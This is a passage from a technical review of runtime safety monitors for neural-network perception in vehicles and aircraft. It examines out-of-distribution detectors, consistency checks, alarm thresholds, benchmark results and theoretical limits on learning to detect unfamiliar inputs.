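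Uncertainty-based monitors compare several predictions for the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several networks trained with different settings or designs, and the monitor raises an alarm when their predictions diverge. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running the image through it many times, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off. Both methods multiply the computing time, which is a serious problem on a vehicle. They also miss errors that all the predictions share, and networks trained on the same images are likely to share errors. According to the 2024 survey, provably accurate uncertainty estimates would be all that a monitor needs, but they take too long to compute in real time, and the fast approximations are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

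Consistency checks compare a model's successive answers. If a detected object disappears from a video for a tenth of a second and then returns, the model probably made an error, since real objects do not vanish so briefly. The limits on what counts as consistent can come from experts or from data. One monitor in the survey translates rules of the highway code into logical conditions. Another learns from examples how a detected object's label normally changes between frames and what size objects normally are in each part of the image.

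These checks take time. At ten images per second, a monitor that needs five images to detect an inconsistency takes half a second, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres. The checks also cannot detect a consistent error, such as a speed-limit sign that the network misreads in the same way in every frame.

### Object detectors and robot controllers

Many of these methods began with classifiers, which give exactly one answer per image. An object detector can fail in more ways. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues list missed objects, detections of objects that are not there, wrong classes and rectangles of the wrong size. The final-layer check that Dario and colleagues put on their runway detector in 2026 is a box monitor adapted to object detection.

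A monitor that scores each reported rectangle cannot catch a missed object, because there is no rectangle to score. Evidence of a missed object has to come from another source, such as earlier frames or another sensor. One method in the 2024 survey runs the detector on similar images from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a possible missed object. Another compares a network's labelled map of the scene with distances from a laser scanner. Both methods depend on the geometry of the scene.

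A network that controls a robot or car may output an action, such as a steering angle, instead of a class, so there is no softmax confidence to read. The engineer also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, because every steering angle is slightly off. Reconstruction still applies, and researchers have used it in simulation to predict when a self-driving car was about to drive unsafely.

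Other monitors for such systems learn from past failures. The survey describes one that uses earlier observations to forecast how well a robot's perception will work, and hands control to a person when the forecast is poor. Another learns from camera images and the state of a self-driving car, recorded in the moments before the car disengaged. These methods can detect warning signs that any measure of familiarity would miss, but they need recorded failures, and a new system has few.

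### Choosing the alarm threshold

Suppose that $s$ is a monitor's score, with higher values for stranger cases, and $t$ is the threshold. The monitor's two error rates are then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P(s > t \mid \text{output correct}), \qquad \text{miss rate} = P(s \le t \mid \text{output wrong}).$$

Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate from correct outputs, which are plentiful. They commonly set $t$ so that a fixed share of familiar images passes. Conformal calibration is a version of this with a statistical guarantee. The miss rate depends on the wrong outputs, so fixing that share gives almost no information about it.

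How often a monitor accepts familiar images is a poor guide to how often it will accept unfamiliar ones. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in a standard set of photographs and set ODIN to accept 95 percent of familiar images. With that same setting, ODIN accepted 0.9 percent of images made of random noise, 22.7 percent of crops from another photograph collection, and 81.1 percent of photographs from the 20 classes left out of training. The network could not classify any photograph from those 20 classes correctly, so every one ODIN accepted was a miss.

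Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 unfamiliar images from each test collection to choose the temperature and the size of the pixel shift. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed to make little difference, though this may not hold for errors in general. Ferreira and colleagues, in the 2021 benchmark, call tuning on unfamiliar images unrealistic because nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes part of the problem by choosing the pixel shift from familiar images alone.

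For the benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues had to devise thresholds using only familiar data. For ODIN, they used the lowest confidence it gave any training image, so the threshold depends entirely on the single most unusual image in the training set. On a dataset with 43 classes of traffic sign, this threshold was 0.0237, where the lowest possible value is 1/43, or 0.0233. For reconstruction, they used the average error in each class. If errors spread evenly around their average, this threshold rejects about half of all familiar images. They acknowledge that other criteria would have given other results, so the benchmark results reflect the thresholds as well as the methods.

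When an engineer knows which inputs the network misclassified, they can measure both how many errors a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built a monitor that records only whether each neuron in a layer is on or off. It raises an alarm when the on/off pattern of a new image differs in more than $\gamma$ neurons from every pattern recorded for the class the network predicts. They tested several values of $\gamma$ on labelled images of handwritten digits, of which the network misclassified 1.19 percent. The last column is calculated from their figures.

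| Differences allowed ($\gamma$) | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that a monitor with $\gamma=2$ almost never raises an alarm and that nearly a third of its alarms are justified. It also misses about 84 percent of the errors. The best setting depends on the fallback. A system that can stop safely at any time can tolerate the alarms at $\gamma=0$, while an aircraft on approach may not be able to.

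Even this choice rests on few cases. If the labelled images were the dataset's usual 10,000 test images, the network made 119 errors, and the monitor with $\gamma=2$ caught 19 of them. Errors that engineers fail to foresee are also the least likely to appear among the labelled images.

### Borderline cases of the definition

Several learned monitors contain enough mathematics or engineering knowledge to make the label "data-based" debatable.

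The on/off monitor of 2018 stores its patterns in a binary decision diagram, a structure that engineers use in formal verification to represent very large sets exactly. To look up a pattern, the monitor follows one branch for each neuron, so lookup time depends on the number of neurons, not the number of stored patterns. Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" that any pattern the monitor reports as unseen really is unseen, and they expect this to make certification easier.

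The guarantee holds, but it concerns the contents of the training set. At $\gamma=0$, nearly nine in ten alarms in the digit experiment fell on correct answers, even though none of those patterns had appeared in training. A safety case needs a claim about the errors the monitor misses, but for an accepted pattern the guarantee shows only that the training set contained a similar one. The monitor stores patterns exactly, but it is still data-based. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) extends both on/off patterns and ranges to allow for bounded differences from the training inputs.

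ODD checks are harder to classify because the same code can be model-based or data-based, depending on where its limit comes from. A rule that rejects images above a certain brightness is model-based if the limit comes from the camera's specification, and data-based if it is the highest value in the training set, as in Dario and colleagues' appearance check. In the second case, the engineer chooses what to measure but takes the limit from the data. Cheng and colleagues note in their tutorial that developers of complex systems often state the ODD incompletely and rely on the collected data to define the rest. In that case, a check with learned limits tests whether an image resembles the collected data, even if it is called an ODD check.

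The robustness radius combines the two families most thoroughly. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use a formal verifier to find this radius, a distance within which no change to the image alters the network's answer, and they reject the image if the radius is too small. The verifier proves the radius, but the link between a large radius and a correct answer has only been observed on test images. With the threshold that Liu and colleagues highlight for one digit classifier, a quarter of the misclassified images had a large enough radius to pass.

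Liu and colleagues call the choice of threshold "non-trivial" and suggest setting it by the false-alarm rate the application can tolerate. The benchmark's label "data-based" therefore fits, although the proof covers every change within the radius, not just the changes someone tried. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS classed the method as an input monitor in 2021 but as an output monitor in their 2024 survey.

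## What tests of data-based monitors have found

The second premise of the 2021 benchmark's argument is that data-based monitors do not give enough confidence for safety-critical use. Ferreira and colleagues based this premise on tests of three monitors: a reconstruction monitor for the input, a two-dimensional version of the box monitor for internal values, and ODIN for the output. Other researchers have since tested newer methods on far larger networks, and their results only partly support the premise.

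### Three monitors on 79 test sets

The monitors protected LeNet, an early image classifier with about 100,000 parameters, tiny by current standards. Ferreira and colleagues trained it on 43 classes of German road sign and, separately, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes. They then built 79 test sets, each mixing ordinary images with images that carried one of five threats: a new class, such as a Belgian road sign shown to the German classifier; a shift in conditions, such as snow or fog; sensor noise; an anomaly so severe that the image lost its meaning, such as a black frame; or an adversarial attack, a small change calculated to make the classifier fail.

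Images arrived one at a time in random order, and an alarm cancelled the classifier's answer.

Their main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let $TP$ be the number of threat images that the monitor rejects, $FN$ the threat images it accepts, $FP$ the ordinary images it rejects and $TN$ the ordinary images it accepts. The coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

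The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a monitor that is always right, −1 for one that is always wrong, and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images carry a threat and a monitor rejects 90 percent of images at random. On average, it catches 180 of the 200 threats, an excellent rate on its own, but it also rejects 720 of the 800 ordinary images. It therefore misses 20 threats and accepts 80 ordinary images. The coefficient is 0 because the product of the two correct counts (180 × 80) equals the product of the two error counts (720 × 20). Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right on 80 percent of these images.

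The paper prints scores for 11 of the 79 test sets. Nine of them are below.

| Ordinary images | Threat | Reconstruction | Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | everyday photographs | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Everyday photographs | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | adversarial attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Everyday photographs | adversarial attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
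| German signs | heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Everyday photographs | heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| German signs | heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everyday photographs | heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Of the 33 printed scores, 29 lie between −0.13 and 0.23. The other four are all from the reconstruction monitor, which did very well on snowy road signs and worse than chance on foggy ones. It may have done poorly on fog because fog removes detail, leaving a smooth image that is easy to rebuild. ODIN came first most often across all the test sets, but the differences between the monitors were not statistically significant.

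Ferreira and colleagues also measured how a monitor affects the whole system when no threat is present. On ordinary road signs, the classifier alone had a coefficient of 0.96. With a monitor attached, this fell to 0.51 for reconstruction, 0.64 for the box and 0.50 for ODIN. On ordinary photographs, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. Some loss is unavoidable, because a monitor that can only cancel answers has few wrong ones to cancel when the classifier is nearly always right. A fall from 0.96 to 0.50 would make the classifier useless for most purposes, but the paper does not explain how a cancelled answer enters this score, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

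The error rates printed beside the coefficients are also questionable. For ODIN on altered photographs, the printed miss rate is 81 percent in all four tests, while the false-alarm rate varies from 8 to 32 percent. Only the altered images differ between these tests, so the miss rate should vary and the false-alarm rate should stay the same. For road signs, ODIN's threshold (the lowest confidence of any training image) should let nearly all ordinary signs pass, yet the printed false-alarm rate is between 85 and 100 percent. Swapped columns would explain both oddities, though not every entry in the tables. Swapping the columns would not change the coefficient, so the finding of near-chance performance still holds. The paper's claim that false alarms were the main weakness of these monitors is less certain.

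Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small network on still images, without a vehicle or simulator, and that later methods might do better. They also write that setting the monitors' parameters from ordinary images alone "drastically decreases" performance. A defender of learned monitors could therefore argue that the detectors were old, the network was small and the thresholds were badly set.

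### Newer detectors and larger networks

*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a September 2026 benchmark by Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, is relevant to all three replies. They combined 21 detectors with eight classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers ranged from 25.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and the smallest was about 250 times the size of LeNet. For each detector, they set the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and removes the objection about thresholds.

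Results for their most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, varied widely across collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows four of the 15 collections, each with whichever of the 21 detectors did best on it. The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming one image in five is unfamiliar, to allow a rough comparison with the 2021 scores.

| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted | Matthews coefficient (calculated) |
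|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.88 |
| NINCO, a set screened by hand | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.53 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.38 |

Even the lowest of these scores is well above nearly all those from 2021. The claim that data-based monitors do no better than chance is therefore out of date for unfamiliar images, at least when the network is large and modern.

The results are still poor for a safety function, since a rate of 1.2 percent on plants does not show that a detector will do as well on harder kinds of unfamiliar objects. The hardest set consists of 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation images. Their original labels were wrong, and human annotators confirmed that each showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because these photographs went through the same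 collection process as the ordinary ones, a detector cannot rely on differences in source or style.

Some of the older collections are easier than their figures suggest, because they contain a few objects that do belong to the 1,000 classes, and the figures count accepting those as an error. NINCO excludes such images, yet the best detector still wrongly accepted about one in six of its images. Reporting the best detector for each collection makes the results look better than an engineer should expect, because an engineer has to choose a detector before knowing which unfamiliar objects will appear.

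Larger networks helped only a little. On the hardest set, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 80.2 percent for the smallest classifier to 64.4 percent for the largest. Greater accuracy does not reliably improve detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of one network design, ResNet-50, that differed only in their training. It tested 21 detectors on each version, using eight collections of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to the level of the standard version, 76 percent, and declined slightly beyond it. Training methods that raise accuracy can bring the network's internal values closer together, which leaves less room between familiar and unfamiliar images.

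No detector was best for every version of the network. The match between detector and training method accounted for 21 percent of the variation in scores, more than either did alone. Several leading detectors did best on the standard version, probably because their designers had developed them on it. An engineer therefore cannot expect the top detector in a published ranking to perform as well on a different network. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned some detectors on samples of unfamiliar images, a practice the 2021 benchmark had ruled out as unrealistic.

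An experiment with a different type of model suggests that the detectors lack information about which unfamiliar objects will appear. Vision-language models classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues added names of things outside the 1,000 classes and rejected photographs that matched those names better. The best model accepted 51.3 percent of the photographs in the hardest set when a language model proposed the extra names, but only 6.0 percent when the researchers supplied the names of the objects actually shown. The model could tell the objects apart well enough, but in operation nobody would have the right list of names.

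Outside image recognition, there may have been no progress. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors of this kind on networks that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had no labelled examples to learn from had a median score within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. Predicting the properties of materials is very different from recognising road signs, but the result is a reason not to assume that a method proven on photographs will work on radar or other sensor data.

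### Errors on familiar images

Most of these scores measure how well a detector recognises unfamiliar images. In their later survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs instead. Krumpl and colleagues measured this for their 56 networks using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and a perfect monitor would score 100 percent.

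| Detector | Unfamiliar images against correct answers | Wrong answers against correct answers, familiar images only |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 90.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| GRAM (statistics from many layers) | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The three detectors were almost equally good at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones. On familiar images, GRAM was no better than chance at finding errors, and the oldest and simplest method, softmax confidence, did best. Krumpl and colleagues count GRAM's insensitivity to errors as a strength because they aimed to detect unfamiliar images, but an engineer who wants to prevent wrong outputs would see it as a serious gap.

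A monitor with an AUROC of 84.8 percent can still miss many errors. If the scores of correct and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 42 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. To catch 99 percent of errors, it would have to reject about 81 percent of the correct answers. Real scores will not follow bell curves exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the softmax score, used alone on such a network, is far from the 1 percent miss rate that would be enough for one layer among several.

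### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Detection scores leave out what happens to the vehicle after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that can include it. Let $f$ be the component, $m$ its monitor and $f^*$ an ideal component that is always correct. Let $R^S$ be a score for the safety of what follows from an output and $R^M$ a score for progress with the task. Averaged over the conditions of use, the measures are

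$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big],\\
\text{residual hazard} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big],\\
\text{availability cost} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the danger that remains. Together they equal the danger of the component without a monitor. Availability cost is the useful work lost to alarms.

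In the simplest version of these metrics, every wrong output counts as equally dangerous and every rejection as safe. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct output. Residual hazard may therefore be low only because the component rarely makes errors.

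Guerin and colleagues compared this simple version with one that counts accidents. In a driving simulator, a car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked vehicles. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels in the camera image. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

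| How the researchers scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wrong outputs, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors when scored image by image, with little loss of availability. When scored by driving outcomes, it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut driving time by 80 percent. This loss of driving time was high partly because each run ended as soon as the car braked, so a single false alarm could cut most of a run. A real car could continue after braking, but the experiment also left out the risk of braking suddenly.

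The gap was also wide in a test of emergency landing for drones. The monitor rejected about 80 percent of the unsafe landing areas that the network proposed, but it removed only about a third of the danger when judged by where the drone would finally come down. If the monitor rejected a good landing area, the drone could be left with no better option than opening a parachute where it was. Image-by-image scores, which the runway study uses, therefore likely overstate how much a monitor improves the safety of the whole system.

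### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied the simple version of these measures to their runway detector, which erred on 20.2 percent of the 2,212 test images. They tested the cone, appearance and final-layer checks separately and in combination. All figures in the table are percentages. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are the published values, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

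| Checks switched on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors that random rejection would catch | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| Appearance | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| Final layer | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| Cone and final layer | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
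| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 8.2 | 17.7 |

With all three checks on, the residual hazard falls from 20.2 to 10.5 percent, mostly because the checks reject 40.8 percent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 8.2 points of error, against the 9.7 points that the checks caught. Of the outputs that the checks accept, 17.7 percent are still wrong, so relying on an accepted rectangle is only slightly safer than using no monitor.

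The 1.5-point difference is about 33 images. The test set has about 28 images per runway, so one or two unusual runways could account for much of the difference. On the scale used in the 2021 benchmark, the three checks together have a Matthews coefficient of about 0.07.

The final-layer check caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have, and its coefficient of about 0.15 is higher than that of the full set of checks. The appearance check was barely better than chance. Adding it to the other two checks made the system reject an extra 13 percent of all images but hardly changed the share of wrong outputs among the accepted images.

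The cone check deserves to be judged more leniently because it is meant to enforce the ODD, whether or not the network would have got the image right. The test set also contains many positions outside the cone, where an aircraft on a normal approach would seldom be. The loss of availability in service could therefore be much lower than 15.9 percent.

Dario and colleagues repeated the test on 15 altered versions of the images, using five kinds of disturbance at three strengths. In six of these versions, including all three strengths of random noise, the appearance check left a residual hazard of zero to three decimal places. The safety gain and availability cost add up to 1.000 in five of the six versions and to 0.998 in the other, which means that the check reduced the hazard by rejecting every image or very nearly every image.

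Whether such a rejection is sensible depends on how accurate the network still is. Under the strongest noise, it was wrong on 81.6 percent of images, so discarding every output is reasonable. Under the mildest noise, it was still right on 68.1 percent, and the check discarded almost all of those correct outputs too. Dario and colleagues argue that high rejection rates are acceptable here because such disturbances are rare in practice. Their argument is fair if the aircraft has a safe alternative whenever a disturbance occurs.

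Some disturbances made a check worse than chance. Under medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the appearance check rejected 22 percent of the correct outputs and 16 percent of the wrong ones. Under the strongest noise, the final-layer check rejected 46 percent of the correct outputs and 6 percent of the wrong ones. The second result probably occurred because noise often stopped the network from reporting any runway, so the final-layer check had no rectangle to examine and raised no alarm.

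Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate a framework for combining different kinds of check, not to find the best monitors. They used the smallest version of a standard object detector so that it could run in real time. They conclude that these monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

### How far the premise holds

The results of the 2021 benchmark, on small classifiers, and the runway study, on an object detector, agree closely. In both, simple monitors with limits set from normal training data were only slightly better than chance at identifying the cases they should reject. The studies are not fully independent, because both come from LAAS-CNRS and share a senior researcher, Jérémie Guiochet. The second premise is well supported for monitors of this type, but neither study can support it for learned monitors in general, because neither tested a strong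 detector on a strong network.

In the best cases on newer benchmarks, a modern detector stops nearly 99 percent of the images that are unfamiliar to a network while rejecting 5 percent of ordinary ones. That would be a useful layer of protection in many systems. But on the same network, even the best available detector lets through up to 65 percent of unfamiliar images from another source. Some detectors that work well on unfamiliar images also cannot find the network's errors on familiar ones at all.

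In these tests, no learned monitor reliably removed nine in ten errors on both familiar and unfamiliar images without raising too many false alarms. The second premise therefore reasonably describes the monitors tested so far, although "no better than chance" is now too harsh for the best of them. Larger networks and newer detectors have already raised the scores, so these results don't show whether the remaining shortfall is permanent.

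## Whether the shortfall comes from learning from data

Data-based monitors might fall short because the methods are immature, or because examples cannot provide what a monitor needs. Ferreira and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the next step is to add model-based monitors, but only the second explanation would support that conclusion.

There are three reasons to think the shortfall is inherent in learning from data. Most learned monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, though their purpose is to catch errors. No detector can recognise every possible kind of unfamiliar input. And a monitor trained on the component's data may fail in the same cases as the component. The best counter-argument is conformal calibration, a statistical method that bounds the miss rate using only recorded cases.

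### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. Nobody can build such a detector, but researchers can simulate one in a test because they know which images they added. The team used three standard image collections, with two networks for each, and paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images, giving 54 test cases. Of the nine sets, three showed new classes, three had altered brightness, blur or resolution, and three contained adversarial attacks.

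The simulated detector rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. It should work best when the unfamiliar images belong to new classes, because the network cannot classify those correctly. Even with new classes, it missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in at least half of the 18 cases. The missed errors were all on familiar images. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

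These results depend on how common unfamiliar images are. If a share $u$ of all images shows new classes, and the network errs on a share $e$ of familiar images, the perfect detector catches this share of the errors:

$$\frac{u}{u+(1-u)\,e}.$$

If a network gets 5 percent of familiar images wrong, the detector catches 95 percent of the network's errors when half of all images are unfamiliar, but only 17 percent when one image in 100 is. Tests that use many unfamiliar images therefore make such a detector look much safer than it would be in ordinary use.

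Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at catching unfamiliar images. A developer who chooses a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

Guérin and colleagues see this as a mistake about goals, which engineers can correct without giving up on data. The same methods can serve either goal, and labelled datasets make it easy to score a monitor on how well it catches errors. The researchers also suggest fitting a monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and such images can stretch a box monitor's boxes considerably. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, a small gain but consistent across the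 test cases. The share of alarms that flagged real errors stayed at about 68 percent.

Later work has only partly adopted this goal. Dario and colleagues scored their runway monitors on the network's errors. They reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for checks on the input alone, because a strange value inside the network may come from a strange image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor trained to predict the safety risk of the component's output. Valentin and colleagues propose checking whether runway images contain the features that the network's final stage relies on. This could catch an image that looks normal and gets a confident answer but lacks those features.

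By contrast, *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing a correctness monitor by checking whether it flags artificially altered data as unfamiliar. A monitor could pass that test and still accept every error the model makes on ordinary images.

Changing the goal may not be enough if the monitor lacks the necessary information. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance between activations separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so both produced similar activations.

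Li and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in four larger classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each, they trained a simple linear detector on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no monitor has in practice. Even this detector could not cleanly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. A more flexible detector might separate the same activations better, and a monitor with its own network, trained on more varied images, need not use the classifier's activations at all. Li and colleagues' description of the remaining error as "irreducible" is therefore too strong.

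They also found that the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the features that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images. But features chosen for one unfamiliar set could make detection worse on others. This problem is harder to overcome because, although the network often had useful information, nobody could tell which part of it to use without knowing which unfamiliar images the monitor would encounter.

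### Limits on what a detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined this difficulty mathematically. They extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setting, a training algorithm sees $n$ familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. Leaving aside which class a familiar image belongs to, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the share of familiar inputs that detector $h$ rejects and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. If unfamiliar inputs make up a share $\alpha$ of those met in use, the overall error rate is

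$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

Detection is learnable if, as $n$ grows, the algorithm's expected error rate approaches the lowest that any permitted detector could achieve. This must hold for every value of $\alpha$ and every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if every pair of distributions is allowed. Suppose, for example, that one badly blurred image accounts for 10 percent of familiar inputs and all unfamiliar ones. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is unfamiliar, accepting the image gives an error rate of $\alpha$, and rejecting it gives $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Rejecting it is better only when $\alpha$ is above one in 11. The training images are all familiar, so they contain no information about $\alpha$, however many there are.

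The example relies on an image that can be either familiar or unfamiliar, but detection can also be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for any family of detectors with three properties: for each possible input, some detector rejects it; some detectors accept unlimited numbers of different inputs; and the family has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family's detectors can accept and reject in every possible combination. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

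The theorem does not apply when the number of possible inputs is finite, which is strictly true of digital images, but this exception is of little practical help. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel can take about $10^{7398}$ forms. Fang and colleagues show that, with a single familiar class, learning in the finite case requires a family containing practically every possible detector.

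Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found more favorable conditions for learning OOD detection by allowing the amount of training data to depend on the familiar distribution.

| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable if the amount of data may depend on the familiar distribution | Learnable with an amount of data fixed in advance |
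|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one kind varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They never coincide, and the familiar inputs are spread over a region without dents or holes | Yes | No |

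The gap makes a simple method work. The monitor accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example. Every unfamiliar input is farther than $\tau$ from all training examples, so the monitor never accepts one, even when it has few examples. With few examples it also rejects many familiar inputs, but these false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region.

Covering the region can take an enormous amount of data. Suppose the familiar inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of $10\tau$. One example covers at most a cube with sides of $2\tau$, so covering the region takes at least $5^d$ examples in $d$ dimensions. That is 25 in two dimensions and about 95 trillion in 20. Real images follow patterns that confine them to a much smaller part of the space, which probably helps explain why detectors work as well as they do.

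In practice, a road-sign monitor doesn't have to cope with every conceivable distribution, and Fang and colleagues accept this point. They prove that when there are finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, one detector must be nearly the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. They expect detection to succeed when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, but they don't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

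These conditions concern the unfamiliar inputs, so nobody can confirm them from familiar training data alone. A gap between road signs and photographs of clothing is plausible, but one between German and Belgian road signs is much less clear, and arguing for it would require knowledge of the signs and the camera.

The theorems also apply to detecting unfamiliar inputs, not to detecting errors. If engineers can record and label the errors the component makes in use, predicting further errors of the same kind is an ordinary learning problem, and the theorems do not rule out solving it.

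### Shared blind spots

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several safeguards at once. For example, two reliable pumps may both stop because they share a power supply. For a learned monitor, the shared cause could be the training data. If annotators labelled some 80 km/h signs as 30, the monitored component may learn the mistake, and a monitor fitted to the same labels will treat the wrong answer as normal.

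Shared activations can have the same effect. In Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs, the network lacked features for telling dogs from cats, so it can mistake a dog for a cat and produce activations that look normal for a cat. Even a monitor with a separate network may share a weakness if it receives the same image, because neither network can recover detail lost to glare.

However, a component and a monitor that learned from the same data do not always fail on the same inputs. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues mention an overturned truck as something a perception network may never have seen. If neither the component's nor the monitor's training data included overturned trucks, the component may misidentify one while the monitor raises an alarm because the truck is unfamiliar. Wrong labels and missing features are more dangerous than missing examples because they can make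 an error look familiar to the monitor.

Engineers can reduce these problems by giving the monitor different data, a different network or a different sensor, but they still cannot assume that its performance, once measured, will stay the same. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate monitor braked when a crash was near, using a laser scanner that the driving network did not have.

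The researchers saved the driving network at several stages of training and tested each version on the same routes, in different traffic and weather. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each trip exactly and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor's coverage was the share of these crashes that it prevented.

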